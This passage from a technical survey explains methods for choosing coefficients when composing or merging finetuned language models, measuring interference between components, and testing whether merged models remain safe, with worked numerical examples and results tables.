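A search builds candidate models, tests each one and keeps the best. Testing every combination is impractical, since eight components with five possible coefficients each give 390,625 candidates. Bayesian optimization chooses each new candidate based on the scores so far, and Song and Zheng report that it needs far fewer tests than evolutionary search. In *A Broader Look at Model Merging* (2026), Bayesian optimization generally found the best coefficients for language models after testing 20 to 50 candidates.

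In *SLIM*, Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026) replace most of the testing with prediction. They test every component alone and the equal average of every pair, fit a quadratic surface through the scores, and choose the coefficients summing to 1 where that surface is highest. Suppose component A scores 60, B scores 50 and their equal average scores 65. If x is A's coefficient, the quadratic through these points is 50 + 50x − 40x², which peaks at x = 0.625 with a predicted score of 65.6.

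For eight components this requires 36 tests, which took 4 to 5 GPU hours for models of 8 and 9 billion weights. On 150 new mixtures of all eight components, the predicted and measured average scores had rank correlations of 0.94 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.96 for Llama-3.1-8B. Predictions for single skills were less reliable, and the correlation for Gemma's mathematics score was −0.24.

The next table gives average scores on the tests used to choose the coefficients and on different tests of the same five skills.

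| Choice of coefficients | Gemma, selection tests | Gemma, new tests | Llama, selection tests | Llama, new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single component | 58.5 | 49.8 | 54.8 | 46.5 |
| Best single component or equal pair | 65.3 | 52.1 | 57.4 | 43.2 |
| Highest point of the fitted surface | 66.2 | 50.3 | 56.6 | 47.3 |
| Bayesian optimization, 36 tests | 65.3 | 52.7 | 58.4 | 42.8 |

Most of the gain on the selection tests came from trying pairs. In the Llama columns, the best pair beat the best single component by 2.6 points on the selection tests but lost to it by 3.3 points on the new ones. Such a reversal is the main danger of searching, so a builder needs a second set of tests not used in the search.

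A search also optimizes for whatever its tests measure. Here a fifth of the score was safety, measured as the rate of refusing harmful requests, and the fitted surface favored the safety and instruction-following components. The search's lead on Llama's new tests depended on the safety score, although penalizing refusals of harmless requests did not change its rank among methods with the same number of tests.

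Requiring the coefficients to sum to 1 can also lower scores. On Llama, an evolutionary search with 200 tests and without this constraint found coefficients that scored better on the selection tests and summed to 2.5 to 2.8, close to the √k estimate. On Gemma, multiplying the fitted coefficients by 1.5 raised the score on new tests from 50.6 to 53.7.

Another way to save computation is to search on a smaller model. In *αTransfer*, Huang, Tam and colleagues (2026) finetuned three sizes of Qwen3 on the same four tasks. Coefficient settings ranked similarly on the 0.6B and 4B versions, with a correlation of 0.90. The coefficient found on the small model gave the 4B model an accuracy of 76.0, compared with 71.9 for a plain average. This matched the accuracy of a direct search in a tenth of the time. However, the language-model tests transferred only one coefficient, shared by all four components.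 Transferring a separate coefficient for each task between image models gave accuracy 1 to 7 points lower than a direct search. The method also requires training a small copy of every component.

### Regression on scored samples

Regression avoids building candidate models altogether. Hamidieh and colleagues developed PoEM to predict what reinforcement learning on a new reward would produce, and its coefficients come from a small calibration set. The program

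1. collects a few responses to each prompt, written by the reference model or, if the components have moved far from it, by the components;
2. scores every response with the new reward;
3. computes every component's log-ratio for every response;
4. centers the numbers within each prompt, by subtracting the prompt's average score from its scores and its average log-ratio from each component's log-ratios;
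5. finds the coefficients that best predict the centered scores from the centered log-ratios times beta, with a small penalty on large coefficients;
6. checks the prediction on prompts left out of the fit;
7. generates text with the product formula, one token at a time.

The program uses each log-ratio as a proxy for the reward that its component learned, so it fits the new reward to those learned rewards. If the original reward functions are available, the program can use their scores instead.

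Here is an invented case with one prompt, four responses and a beta of 1.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New reward | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| New reward, centered | 3 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Component A's log-ratio, centered | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Component B's log-ratio, centered | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1.5 × A + 1 × B | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

Least squares gives coefficients of 1.5 and 1. The errors are all 0.5 in size, so their squares add up to 1, while the squares of the centered rewards add up to 14. The coverage score is the share of the variation that the components explain:

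coverage = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared centered rewards)

In this case it is 0.93. PoEM computes it on the held-out prompts, so a close fit to the calibration data can't inflate it.

Centering matters because some prompts get high scores whatever the response, and these differences between prompts don't affect which response is best. For components trained with the reinforcement learning method GRPO, about 100 prompts with four centered responses each gave nearly the same coefficients as the full set of 323 prompts (cosine similarity 0.94). With one uncentered response to each of 320 prompts, the similarity was only 0.38.

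### How well the regression predicts training

Hamidieh and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-0.6B on 20 automatically measured text properties, such as readability. They trained one set with GRPO, which scores responses that the model generates during training, and another with DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse responses. They used PPO to train two smaller sets from reward models. They also trained a model directly on each combined reward and compared PoEM with it.

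In the table, a reward error of 0 means a method matched the trained model's gain in reward, and 1 means it was as far off as the reference model. Distance is the method's KL divergence from the trained model, divided by the reference model's. All figures are medians.

| Components (combined rewards tested) | Error, fitted coefficients | Error, true coefficients | Error, second training run | Distance, true coefficients |
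|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, text properties (32) | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| DPO, text properties (32) | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 1.05 |
| PPO, four reward models (8) | 0.05 | 0.08 | not run | 0.29 |
| PPO, helpfulness and harmlessness (3) | 0.07 | 0.22 | not run | 0.58 |

The second training run shows how much reinforcement learning varies from run to run. PoEM's error was close to that level for the DPO components, but its fitted coefficients had more than twice the error for the GRPO ones. That comparison is a little unfair because the researchers repeated the training for only some of the rewards. On the nine GRPO rewards they repeated, PoEM with the true coefficients had the same median error as the second run, though the second run had a lower error on six of them. The single GRPO component with the largest coefficient also did about as well as PoEM, so mixing the GRPO components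 helped little.

With the DPO components, PoEM recovered most of the reward gain, but its behavior differed from the trained model's. It was closer to the trained model than the reference was in only 13 of 32 cases. With the other three sets of components, it was closer in every case.

The first two rows also needed an adjustment to the composition strength, the factor that multiplies all the coefficients. GRPO divides rewards by their spread, and DPO keeps only which response won. A model trained on a mix of eight rewards therefore moves about as far from the reference as a model trained on one. Averaging eight weakly related log-ratios, by contrast, gives a much smaller change. PoEM compensates with

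strength = √(weighted average of the components' squared log-ratio sizes / squared size of their weighted sum)

For k unrelated log-ratios of equal size and weight, the strength is √k, so each coefficient becomes 1/√k, as in the geometric rule for weights. The program can compute the strength from the reference model's responses without further training.

In a test on school competition mathematics, one component learned to give correct answers and the other to give short ones. For three mixes of the two rewards, PoEM with the true coefficients was within 1.3 percentage points of the trained model's accuracy and 15 tokens of its average length. The best single component was off by up to 10 points or 88 tokens. In a similar test, Qwen3-1.7B had to call software tools after brief reasoning. PoEM at a strength of 1 recovered the whole gain at three of four settings, but at the two that valued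 brevity most, it overshot and reasoned more briefly than the trained model.

### Rewards that no combination matches

Setting the coefficients is harder when the target reward is not a sum of the components' rewards. To test this case, the researchers held out one component at a time from three sets and predicted it from the others. A prediction failed if it recovered less than half of the reward gain and was no closer to the held-out model than the reference was. This happened in 15 of the 27 predictions with low coverage and 3 of the 23 with high coverage, and those 3 all had DPO components.

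This definition of failure is lenient, because a model can recover half the reward while moving away from the behavior it is meant to predict. Coverage also works better for ranking rewards than as a fixed cutoff. The researchers used a cutoff of 0.3 for two of the sets, but every score in the third fell below it, so they split that set at the median of a variant score. In another set, PoEM recovered 56 to 83 percent of the gains for held-out rewards even though their coverage was near zero, because the reward models in that set largely agreed.

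Raising the strength can't make up for low coverage. Suppose training on the new reward would move the log-ratio 1 unit in a direction that the components can produce and 2 units in a perpendicular direction that they can't. Coverage is then 1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.2. The reference model is 2.24 units from the trained model, and the composed model at its best strength is 2 units away. Tripling that strength moves the composed model 2 units too far in the available direction and leaves it 2 units short in the perpendicular one. Its distance from the trained model grows to 2.83 units, which is farther than the reference model.

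The experiments followed this pattern. With GRPO components, raising the strength from 0.5 to 2 increased median recovery from 0.18 to 0.64 for rewards with high coverage, but to only 0.26 for rewards with low coverage. With components trained on ten varied reward models, tuning the strength against the trained model raised recovery to 0.67 for rewards with lower coverage, but left the composed model twice as far from the trained model as the reference was. Fixing low coverage requires adding another component.

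PoEM could be most useful when a reward takes a lot of computation, because it needs the reward only for the calibration set. In one test, it combined five components trained on small reward models to predict the result of training on a related reward model with 8 billion weights. The composed model matched the trained model's reward, and on 325 of 347 prompts it was closer to the trained model than a second training run was. With nine components trained on other groups' reward models, it recovered only 60 percent of the gain from training. Sampling 16 responses from the reference model and keeping the one the large reward model scored highest recovered 70 percent.

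### Different weights, similar outputs

New rewards are often easier to reach than their formulas would imply. The weight changes of the 20 GRPO components were nearly perpendicular to one another, as if each run had learned something unrelated, but their log-ratios overlapped heavily. Hamidieh and colleagues measured the overlap with the effective rank, which counts how many directions carry the variation. Two equally important directions have an effective rank of 2, and a 90 to 10 split has one of about 1.4. The log-ratios had about half the effective rank of the rewards that produced them.

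Perpendicular weight changes can have the same effect because a network has far more weights than distinct behaviors. For example, if a logit equals u + v, one finetuning run can raise u by 0.1 and another can raise v by 0.1, and both shift the logit by the same amount. The angle between two components' task vectors can therefore be a misleading measure of whether they overlap, and comparing their log-ratios on real responses is a better test.

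The overlap also explains why PoEM can work for a reward that the other rewards can't express. In the set with ten varied reward models, the other nine rewards explained a median of 50 percent of the variation in a held-out reward, while the other nine log-ratios explained 88 percent of the variation in a held-out log-ratio. Perhaps the reference model has only a few behaviors that are easy to strengthen, and many rewards strengthen the same ones. But the size of the effect depends on the text. On responses written by these ten components, the effective ranks were closer, at 6.1 for the log-ratios and 8.0 for the rewards.

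Almost all of these language experiments used a model with 0.6 billion weights, and the tests of text properties used only 30 prompts and short responses. Larger models and longer training could produce changes that a small set of components can't express.

The researchers also did not test whether PoEM predicts rare side effects, which it could miss. Suppose the composed model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 draws, and the new reward mistakenly scores it 12 × beta higher than the regression predicts. Optimal training would multiply the response's odds by e^12, about 163,000, and the trained model would give it 94 percent of the time. A calibration set of 1,292 responses, the size used for the text properties, would probably not contain this response, so coverage could look excellent even though the preview missed the reward's most important effect.

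### Favoring the worst-served objective

Fixed coefficients may work well on average but sacrifice one objective entirely on a particular prompt. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) choose new coefficients every few tokens to protect whichever objective is doing worst. Their method, RMOD, uses a value function for each objective instead of adding finetuned models together. Each value function is a small model that predicts the final reward from an unfinished response.

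RMOD draws 16 continuations of 16 tokens each from the reference model and scores them for every objective. It then finds the coefficients, summing to 1, that make the weighted scores as low as possible, and keeps the continuation that scores highest under those coefficients. Suppose one continuation scores 3 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 for both. The first scores higher under equal coefficients, but RMOD puts all the weight on harmlessness and therefore keeps the second.

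With Gemma 2 2B, GPT-4o scored responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a method won when the lower of its two scores beat the reference model's lower score. RMOD won 59.1 percent of the time and the same procedure with equal coefficients won 57.6 percent. Even with a thousand prompts, a gap that small could be chance. RMOD's advantage was larger when the reward models did the scoring. MOD and reward soups, with hand-set coefficients from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, had lower worst-case rewards than the equal-coefficient version. That is weak evidence about hand-set coefficients, because the block-by-block methods also picked the best of 16 continuations for each block.

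That selection slows generation. RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 0.32 for a single model. A model finetuned on RMOD's responses kept a win rate of 57.9 percent at the single model's speed. The approach also assumes that the rewards share a scale. If harmlessness scores are always lower than helpfulness scores, RMOD will treat harmlessness as the worst-served objective on every prompt, whether or not the response is dangerous.

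### A gate that sets coefficients for every token

A response to a programming problem may need mathematics first and code afterwards. *DLLG* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) trains a gate to change the coefficients as the text develops. The gate is a 0.5B language model with a few added weights. At each token, it takes the internal activations of all the components as input and assigns each component a coefficient between 0 and 1, which multiplies that component's logits before they are added together.

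To train the gate, the researchers had each component answer about 24,000 mathematics and programming questions and used a program to mark the answers right or wrong. They then trained the gate on the correct solutions to predict, at every token, which components had answered that question correctly. The components stayed frozen. Because every token in a solution gets the same label, the labels don't directly indicate which component is best at each point, and the gate has to learn this from differences between contexts.

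The table shows averages over eight tests of mathematics, code and reasoning for three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion weights each: a general assistant, a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 41.0 |
| Averaged weights | 38.6 |
| Averaged token probabilities | 46.6 |
| Best router, choosing one model per question | 48.3 |
| DLLG | 49.6 |

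With 0.5B components the gain was smaller, at 33.8 compared with 32.9 for the best alternative and 31.4 for the best single model.

A stricter baseline, using the highest-scoring of the three models on each test, would average 49.8 at the larger size. Most of the gate's advantage therefore probably comes from identifying the type of question. The clearest sign that it does more than this is on Code-R1, a set of programming problems, where DLLG solved 20.0 percent and the best of the three models solved 15.3 percent. In the examples shown, the gate gave the mathematics model more weight in the early reasoning and the coding model more weight once the code began.

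The method depends on answers that a program can check, and none of its tests covered safety or tone. A gate also makes a composed model harder to oversee. An overseer can tell from fixed coefficients how much a safety component contributes, but a gate can reduce that contribution to nearly zero on the prompts where it matters. To catch such drops, the overseer would have to record the coefficients during generation.

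## Measuring interference between components

After choosing the coefficients, a builder still has to check whether each component has its intended effect when combined with the others. Two components may change the same token's logit in opposite directions, and adding the logits doesn't resolve this conflict. If the builder adds weights, the merged network's logit changes may also differ from the sum of the components' logit changes. Either problem can be severe when the other is absent, so they need different measurements.

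### When composition is provably clean

Conflict is impossible if at most one component departs from the reference at each step. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* contains the proof, which is easiest to follow with its two letter-replacing components, A-to-B and C-to-D. With a reference that copies its input, the product formula handles "CAT" as follows:

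1. At the first letter, the A-to-B component agrees with the reference, so its ratio to the reference is 1. The formula reduces to the C-to-D component's own probabilities, and the model writes D.
2. At the second letter, only the A-to-B component departs from the reference, so the model writes B.
3. At the third letter, all the ratios are 1, and the model copies T.

The general proof repeats this argument for every token. No step needs rescaling, so multiplying the steps together shows that each component fully controls its own part of the text. When the researchers trained tiny models on two replacements of this kind, the composed model handled every unseen string correctly.

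A second version of the theorem lets the text so far determine when each component is active, so the parts don't have to be fixed positions. In a trigonometry proof, one component could apply the identity sin² + cos² = 1 and another sec² − tan² = 1, while the reference generates the algebra in between. The composition is clean if no step requires both identities.

A third version covers components that change different features of a text, such as two aspects of style, rather than different tokens. Its proof equates the token-by-token rule with the product over whole texts, leaving out the rescaling at each step. The proof therefore supports composition over whole texts, but not the token-by-token method that the researchers ran.

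Helpfulness and harmlessness break the condition because both rewards depend on the whole reply, and the same few words often determine both. Suppose a user asks how to open a lock without the key, and the reference model begins its reply with "Sure" or "Sorry" with probability 0.5 each. The helpfulness component gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the harmlessness component gives 0.1 and 0.9. With coefficients of 1, the formula gives 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.18 for both words. After rescaling, each has probability 0.5 again, so the composed model chooses its first word as if neither finetuning run had happened.

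### Results with language models

The same paper tested the formula on Gemma 2 2B with one component for mathematics and one for coding. The last column below is the reference's score plus the separate gains from both components.

| Test | Reference | Coding | Mathematics | Composed | Gains added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 50.2 | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 16.3 | 16.7 | 25.5 | 24.2 | 25.9 |
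| HumanEval+ (programming) | 3.7 | 24.4 | 13.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 33.9 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 39.4 | 37.0 |

The coding component alone did not change the GSM8K score, but adding it to the mathematics component lowered the score by 9 points. Equal scores don't show that a component behaves like the reference, because it can change how the model writes without changing how often its answers are right. Those changes can still interfere with another component.

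On HumanEval+, the composed model solved ten more of the 164 problems than the coding component. The mathematics component also outperformed the reference on this benchmark, so both components probably changed the same programs. A composition can succeed without meeting the condition that guarantees a clean composition.

With more than two specialists, performance dropped sharply. The model often finished a program and then continued with gibberish, which the researchers attribute to conflicting predictions about when to stop. Every component can differ from the reference on the end marker. Suppose the reference gives the end marker a probability of 0.2 after the last line of a program, the coding component gives it 0.9, and every other component gives it 0.05. The formula then gives the end marker a probability of 0.65 with one other component but 0.29 with two, so a decoder that always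 picks the most likely token keeps writing. The evidence comes from one small base model, and the paper doesn't compare the method with merging weights.

### How often components overlap

Finetuning has little effect on most tokens, so real components come closer to the condition than the lock example suggests. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared finetuned 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 models with their base on competition mathematics. Next-token probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 83 percent of positions after one reinforcement learning recipe, and at more than 98 percent after a more restrictive one. Training on worked examples changes more: in *The Imitation Game* (2026), it left 78.9 percent of positions unshifted, and at 5.5 percent the trained model chose a token that the base model ranked below third.

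Suppose two components each depart from the reference at 17 percent of positions, independently. They will both depart at about 3 percent of positions, or about 14 in a 500-token response. If each departs at only 2 percent of positions, they will overlap about once in every five responses of that length. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because components trained for different purposes may well change the same pivotal tokens, such as the first word of a reply or the words that select a method.

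The condition must also hold on text the composed model generates. In the letter example, the A-to-B component must continue correctly after a D that it would never have generated. A component that stays close to the reference on its own outputs may diverge more from it on another component's outputs.

### The interaction ratio

When the builder adds weights, even components that rarely collide can produce something other than the sum of their effects. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured this with four models: the reference, the reference plus each task vector separately, and the merged model with both. From the first three they computed an additive prediction:

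predicted logits = logits with A only + logits with B only − reference logits

This prediction is what logit mixing would produce from the same components. Adding weights agrees with adding logits to first order, so any gap between the merged model and the prediction comes from higher-order effects. The interaction ratio compares that gap with the distance the merged model has moved:

interaction ratio = average JSD(merged, predicted) / average JSD(merged, reference)

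The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. It is 0 for identical distributions and at most ln 2 (about 0.69). Averaging the numerator and denominator separately prevents prompts where the merged model barely changed from dominating the result.

The three-token example from the beginning shows how to calculate the ratio. The reference distribution is (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), and adding the two components' log-ratios gives a predicted distribution of (0.13, 0.43, 0.43). Suppose merging the weights produces (0.20, 0.40, 0.40) instead. The merged model's divergence is 0.0044 from the prediction and 0.0863 from the reference, so the ratio is 5.1 percent.

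For small differences, JSD behaves like a squared distance, so a ratio of 5 percent means the merged model misses the prediction by roughly 22 percent (the square root of 0.05) of the distance it has moved.

### Which pairs interact, and on which prompts

Zhu, Li and Cai trained low-rank adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics, code, general instructions and safety, using three random seeds for each. They rescaled all the task vectors to the same length because a small change looks additive simply because it is small. They then merged pairs at 36 combinations of coefficients from 0.2 to 1.2 and measured the first token after 60 prompts of each type. The first three columns of numbers are for the 1.5B model.

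| Prompts | Code + mathematics | Code + safety | Difference in points | Difference, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2.5% | 8.5% | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| Instructions | 1.7% | 9.3% | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| Safety | 4.2% | 6.2% | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Mathematics | 2.9% | 3.0% | 0.1 | 2.0 |

Both pairs contain the same code adapter, so the difference between them comes from the other component in each pair. This difference is large on code and instruction prompts and absent on mathematics prompts, at least in the 1.5B model. On code prompts, it was also positive in Llama-3.1-8B (4.9 points) and in a 0.5B model finetuned without adapters (4.4 points). A single number for the interference between two components is therefore misleading unless it is reported with the type of prompt.

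The zero difference on mathematics prompts also needs careful interpretation. On those prompts, the merged code and safety model was 2.4 times as far from its prediction as the merged code and mathematics model was from its own, but it had also moved 2.3 times as far from the reference, so the two models' ratios came out equal. Measuring whole reference answers to public mathematics problems, instead of only the first token, gave a difference of 1.9 points.

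Two control measurements provide reference points for the ratio. A random weight change of the same length combined almost perfectly with the code vectors, giving a ratio of 0.1 to 0.5 percent. Two code adapters that differed only in their random seed had a ratio of 9.3 percent on code prompts, higher than the ratio for code and safety. Zhu and colleagues had predicted that this pair would be near the low end. Adding two similar vectors doubles the movement in one direction, where the network's response is nonlinear, so a linear prediction is inaccurate even though both adapters were trained for the same behavior. A high ratio can therefore mean that two components overlap, without any conflict between them.

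They also tested whether the pattern holds for new components. Before training adapters for summarization and translation, they wrote down that both would interact strongly with safety and general instructions, moderately with code, and weakly with mathematics. Averaged over six types of prompt, all eight comparisons between a predicted high pair and a predicted low pair matched the predictions. But the two groups were close, with the lowest ratio among the high pairs at 9.4 percent and the highest among the low pairs at 8.5 percent. The eight comparisons also reuse the same adapters, so they are not independent. Only 12 ways of assigning the predictions were possible, so a perfect score had a 1 in 12 chance of occurring by luck.

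The finer predictions were less accurate. High pairs exceeded middle pairs in only five of eight comparisons. On code prompts alone, the high and low pairs were in the right order half the time, and on mathematics prompts less than half. This kind of forecast can help a builder decide which pairs to measure first, but it does not replace the measurement.

### How the prompt format hides interference

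The same merged models gave very different results when only the formatting around the prompt changed. Zhu and colleagues presented 60 public code prompts in three ways.

| Format of the same 60 prompts | Code + safety minus code + mathematics |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 6.9 points |
| Alpaca, the instruction template used in training | 0.3 points |
| ChatML, Qwen's own chat template, not used in training | 12.5 points |

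They had expected both templates to shrink the difference. Only the template from training did.

The ratio is lower inside the Alpaca template mostly because its denominator, the merged model's divergence from the reference, is larger there. Every training example used the template, so all the adapters learned to change the next-token distribution sharply when it appears. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, found that the template raised the divergence from the reference about 13-fold, from 0.025 on plain text to 0.32. The divergence from the additive prediction did not shrink, and in some cases it more than doubled. A divergence of 0.002 from the additive prediction would be 8 percent of the divergence from the reference on plain text, but only 0.6 percent inside the template.

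Results with other templates are consistent with this account. Two rewordings of the Alpaca instructions also lowered the ratio in every case, while a meaningless prefix of the same length raised the numerator and denominator together without hiding anything.

Most benchmarks for finetuned models use the training format because the models work best in it. In that format, the adapters' large shared response dominates the output, and the interaction between them has a relatively small effect. A benchmark that is accurate for these prompts can therefore miss how the model behaves when a programming tool sends it a bare code fragment or other software wraps the request differently.

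Pass-or-fail scoring was also too noisy to distinguish a harmless merge from a moderately damaged one. When Zhu and colleagues ran the generated programs, the difference in interaction between the two pairs was 4.1 points on HumanEval+ (95 percent interval −2.4 to 12.6) and about zero on MBPP+.

The template hides interference in some merges but not all. The ratio inside the template was 0.3 percent with two task vectors, 20 percent with four, and 82 percent with six. Low interference in each pair is therefore weak evidence that interference will be low when all six are added.

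### A low ratio does not make a good merge

Zhu then tested whether the interaction causes merged models to perform poorly. Adding six task vectors with coefficients of 1.5 cut the average score on simple code questions to 0.42, from about 0.91 for the code adapter alone. Zhu removed the interaction from the merged model's activations as it ran, which should have raised the score if the interaction had caused the drop. Removing it once, near the output, did not change the code score. Removing it at every token, in up to three late layers, lowered the score to between 0.25 and 0.39.

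The sum of the separate changes was thus enough to break the model, even without any interaction between them. Lowering the coefficients restored performance. In a 7B model with three task vectors, the average loss on code fell from 30 percent at a coefficient of 2 to 15 percent at 1.5 and 11 percent at 1. A builder whose merged model has collapsed should therefore try smaller coefficients before more complex ways of cancelling cross-effects.

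The ratio also failed to identify the best merging method, as the next table shows for the six-vector merge. Trimming, which is also a step in TIES, keeps only the largest fifth of each vector's changes. Activation distance is the average distance between the merged model's internal activations and those of the relevant specialist.

| Method | Code score | Interaction ratio | Activation distance |
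|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 0.84 | 0.93 | 26.7 |
| Trimming only | 0.73 | 0.77 | 31.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.42 | 0.64 | 38.1 |
| DARE | 0.18 | 0.68 | 44.7 |

The method that worked best had the highest interaction ratio, partly because each method was compared with its own additive prediction. When Zhu compared all four methods with the same prediction, their ratios were nearly identical, even though their scores differed widely. Activation distance ranked the methods correctly, and did so again in the most degraded 7B model, tested on GSM8K and HumanEval. In milder 7B merges, the interaction ratio usually ranked them correctly too.

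Activation distance is the better guide here, but four methods are a small sample. The two that worked both discard most of each weight change, so the measure may mainly reflect how far a method moves the model. It is unclear whether activation distance can rank methods that move the model equally far.

### The collapse of two mathematics task vectors

The worst failure involves two components that look highly compatible. Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, finetuned Gemma-3-4B on number theory problems and added the task vector, with a coefficient of 0.8, to 14 of its 34 layers, chosen for their response to such problems. This raised number theory accuracy from 29.6 to 39.4 percent and algebra accuracy from 61.3 to 67.0 percent.

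Adding a second task vector, trained on counting and probability, with both coefficients at 1 lowered algebra to about 50 percent and erased the gain in number theory. With the second coefficient at 0.5, number theory kept most of its improvement. The worst reported damage was to algebra, which neither vector targeted, so testing only the two target subjects would have understated the problem.

Lei and colleagues conclude that the two vectors occupy overlapping parts of weight space. Their experiment can't establish this because they don't report the algebra score with the counting vector alone. If the counting vector lowers that score by itself, the drop they observed may not come from an interaction between the vectors.

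Another possible cause is that the edits changed the model too much in total. The researchers noticed that in their best single-vector edits, the number of layers times the coefficient was always about 11. Adding two vectors at full strength to at least 14 layers each gives a combined total of 28 or more. Adding the number theory vector to all 34 layers had already lowered the algebra score to 58.1 percent on its own. The result comes from one pair of vectors and one 4B model, but it is a good reason not to assume that related skills combine safely.

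### Weight disentanglement

The condition for clean logit mixing separates components by token. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* introduces a similar condition for task arithmetic, called weight disentanglement, that separates them by input. Suppose each task has its own set of inputs and the sets don't overlap. A merged model is disentangled if it behaves on each task's inputs as though only that task's vector had been added, and behaves like the reference model on all other inputs.

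To first order, this means that B's weight change must not shift the outputs on A's inputs. In task-vector notation, g · B = 0 for every such input, where g is the output's gradient with respect to the weights. In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) show that this holds if the reference model uses separate internal features for separate tasks. They acknowledge that pretrained models rarely do, because tasks often share features.

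Their method, OrthoReg, tries to produce the separation during finetuning by adding a penalty that pushes the columns of each layer's weight change to be perpendicular to one another and have length 1. They argue that this also makes different tasks' vectors nearly perpendicular, and their measurements on one image model are consistent with this.

On eight image classification tasks with the largest CLIP model tested, OrthoReg raised the merged model's average accuracy from 84.1 to 88.2 percent. Its accuracy relative to the specialists rose from 89 to 100 percent, which Liu and colleagues describe as almost no interference. Dividing the first measure by the second suggests that the specialists got worse, falling from roughly 94 to 88 percent. For the smallest model, the specialists' drop was larger, from about 91 to 78 percent. The merged models did improve, but the relative score exaggerates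 the improvement because OrthoReg also weakened the specialists.

It is uncertain how well this carries over to language models. The eight image tasks have clearly separate inputs, such as photographs of cars and images of handwritten digits. Helpfulness and harmlessness apply to the same prompts, so the definition of disentanglement doesn't fit them. Perpendicular weight changes can also have heavily overlapping effects on outputs, as the GRPO components in PoEM did. In *PermDoRA* (2026), accounting for the geometry of language model adapters when merging them did not substantially reduce interference. Zhu and colleagues could not predict how new pairs of task vectors would interact from the angles between them, so builders have to run the models to measure interference.

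### A measuring procedure

The following procedure needs the reference, each component alone, and the composed model. Each component should have the same coefficient alone as in the sum.

1. **Collect prompts.** Take at least 60 of each type that the model will meet in use. Prepare every prompt as plain text, in the training template and in the format that users or their software will send.
2. **Look for collisions.** Let the composed model answer the prompts, then run the reference and the components over its answers. At each token, record how far each component's probabilities diverge from the reference's. Count the positions where two or more components depart clearly, and read some of them, paying particular attention to first words and end markers.
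3. **Compute the interaction, if the sum is over weights.** Compare the merged model with the additive prediction for each type and format of prompt. Report the divergence from the prediction and the divergence from the reference separately as well as their ratio, since a change in either can move it. For more than two components, predict the full sum by adding every component's logit change to the reference's logits.
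4. **Add controls.** Replace one component with a random weight change of the same length to find the lowest ratio to expect. Measure a second pair that shares a component with the first. If the budget allows, repeat with components from another training run.
5. **Apply the same subtraction to test scores.** For two components, the interaction in a score is composed − A − B + reference. On GSM8K, the Gemma components give 41.2 − 50.2 − 3.2 + 3.2 = −9.0. Include subjects that no component targeted. With 164 problems and a score near 30 percent, each of the four scores has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so small tests will detect only large effects.
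6. **Find the cause of any loss.** Rerun the failing prompts with the components' logits added instead of their weights. If the loss disappears, the cross-effects of merging are responsible, and adding outputs or retraining the components may be worth the cost. If it remains, lower the coefficients first. If the loss persists at every useful setting, the components probably conflict on the same tokens, and the builder has to decide which one should win.

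## Testing whether a composed model is still safe

A composed model can be unsafe even when its components don't interfere with each other. For example, a safety component added with a small coefficient may work as intended but have too little effect to make the model safe. Safety therefore needs its own tests, and the likely problems depend on which models were combined. A builder may dilute a safe model with an untuned one, combine a safe model with an unsafe one, or combine several models that are each safe alone.

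### Diluting a safe model

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged tuned models back toward their untuned bases to restore their calibration, which instruction tuning tends to destroy. When a well-calibrated model is 70 percent confident, it is right about 70 percent of the time. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, tuning raised the models' average confidence from around 40 percent to over 90 percent without a matching gain in accuracy.

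The researchers interpolated between the two sets of weights, where a coefficient of 0 gives the base model and 1 gives the tuned model. The table shows results for Gemma 3 12B. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. ToxiGen tests toxicity, and higher scores are safer. WMDP measures knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems.

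| Coefficient | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error | Instruction following | ToxiGen | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 55.5 | 54.6 | 58.5 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 86.4 | 56.4 |

At a setting of 0.5, which Hu and colleagues suggest as a simple default, the merged model answers more questions correctly than either parent and has half the tuned model's calibration error. But it loses all of the improvement that tuning made on ToxiGen. At 0.9, it follows instructions almost as well as the tuned model but still loses about two thirds of that improvement. Qwen2.5-7B loses even more at 0.9, falling from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below its base model's 60.3. A builder who tested only helpfulness would miss both drops.

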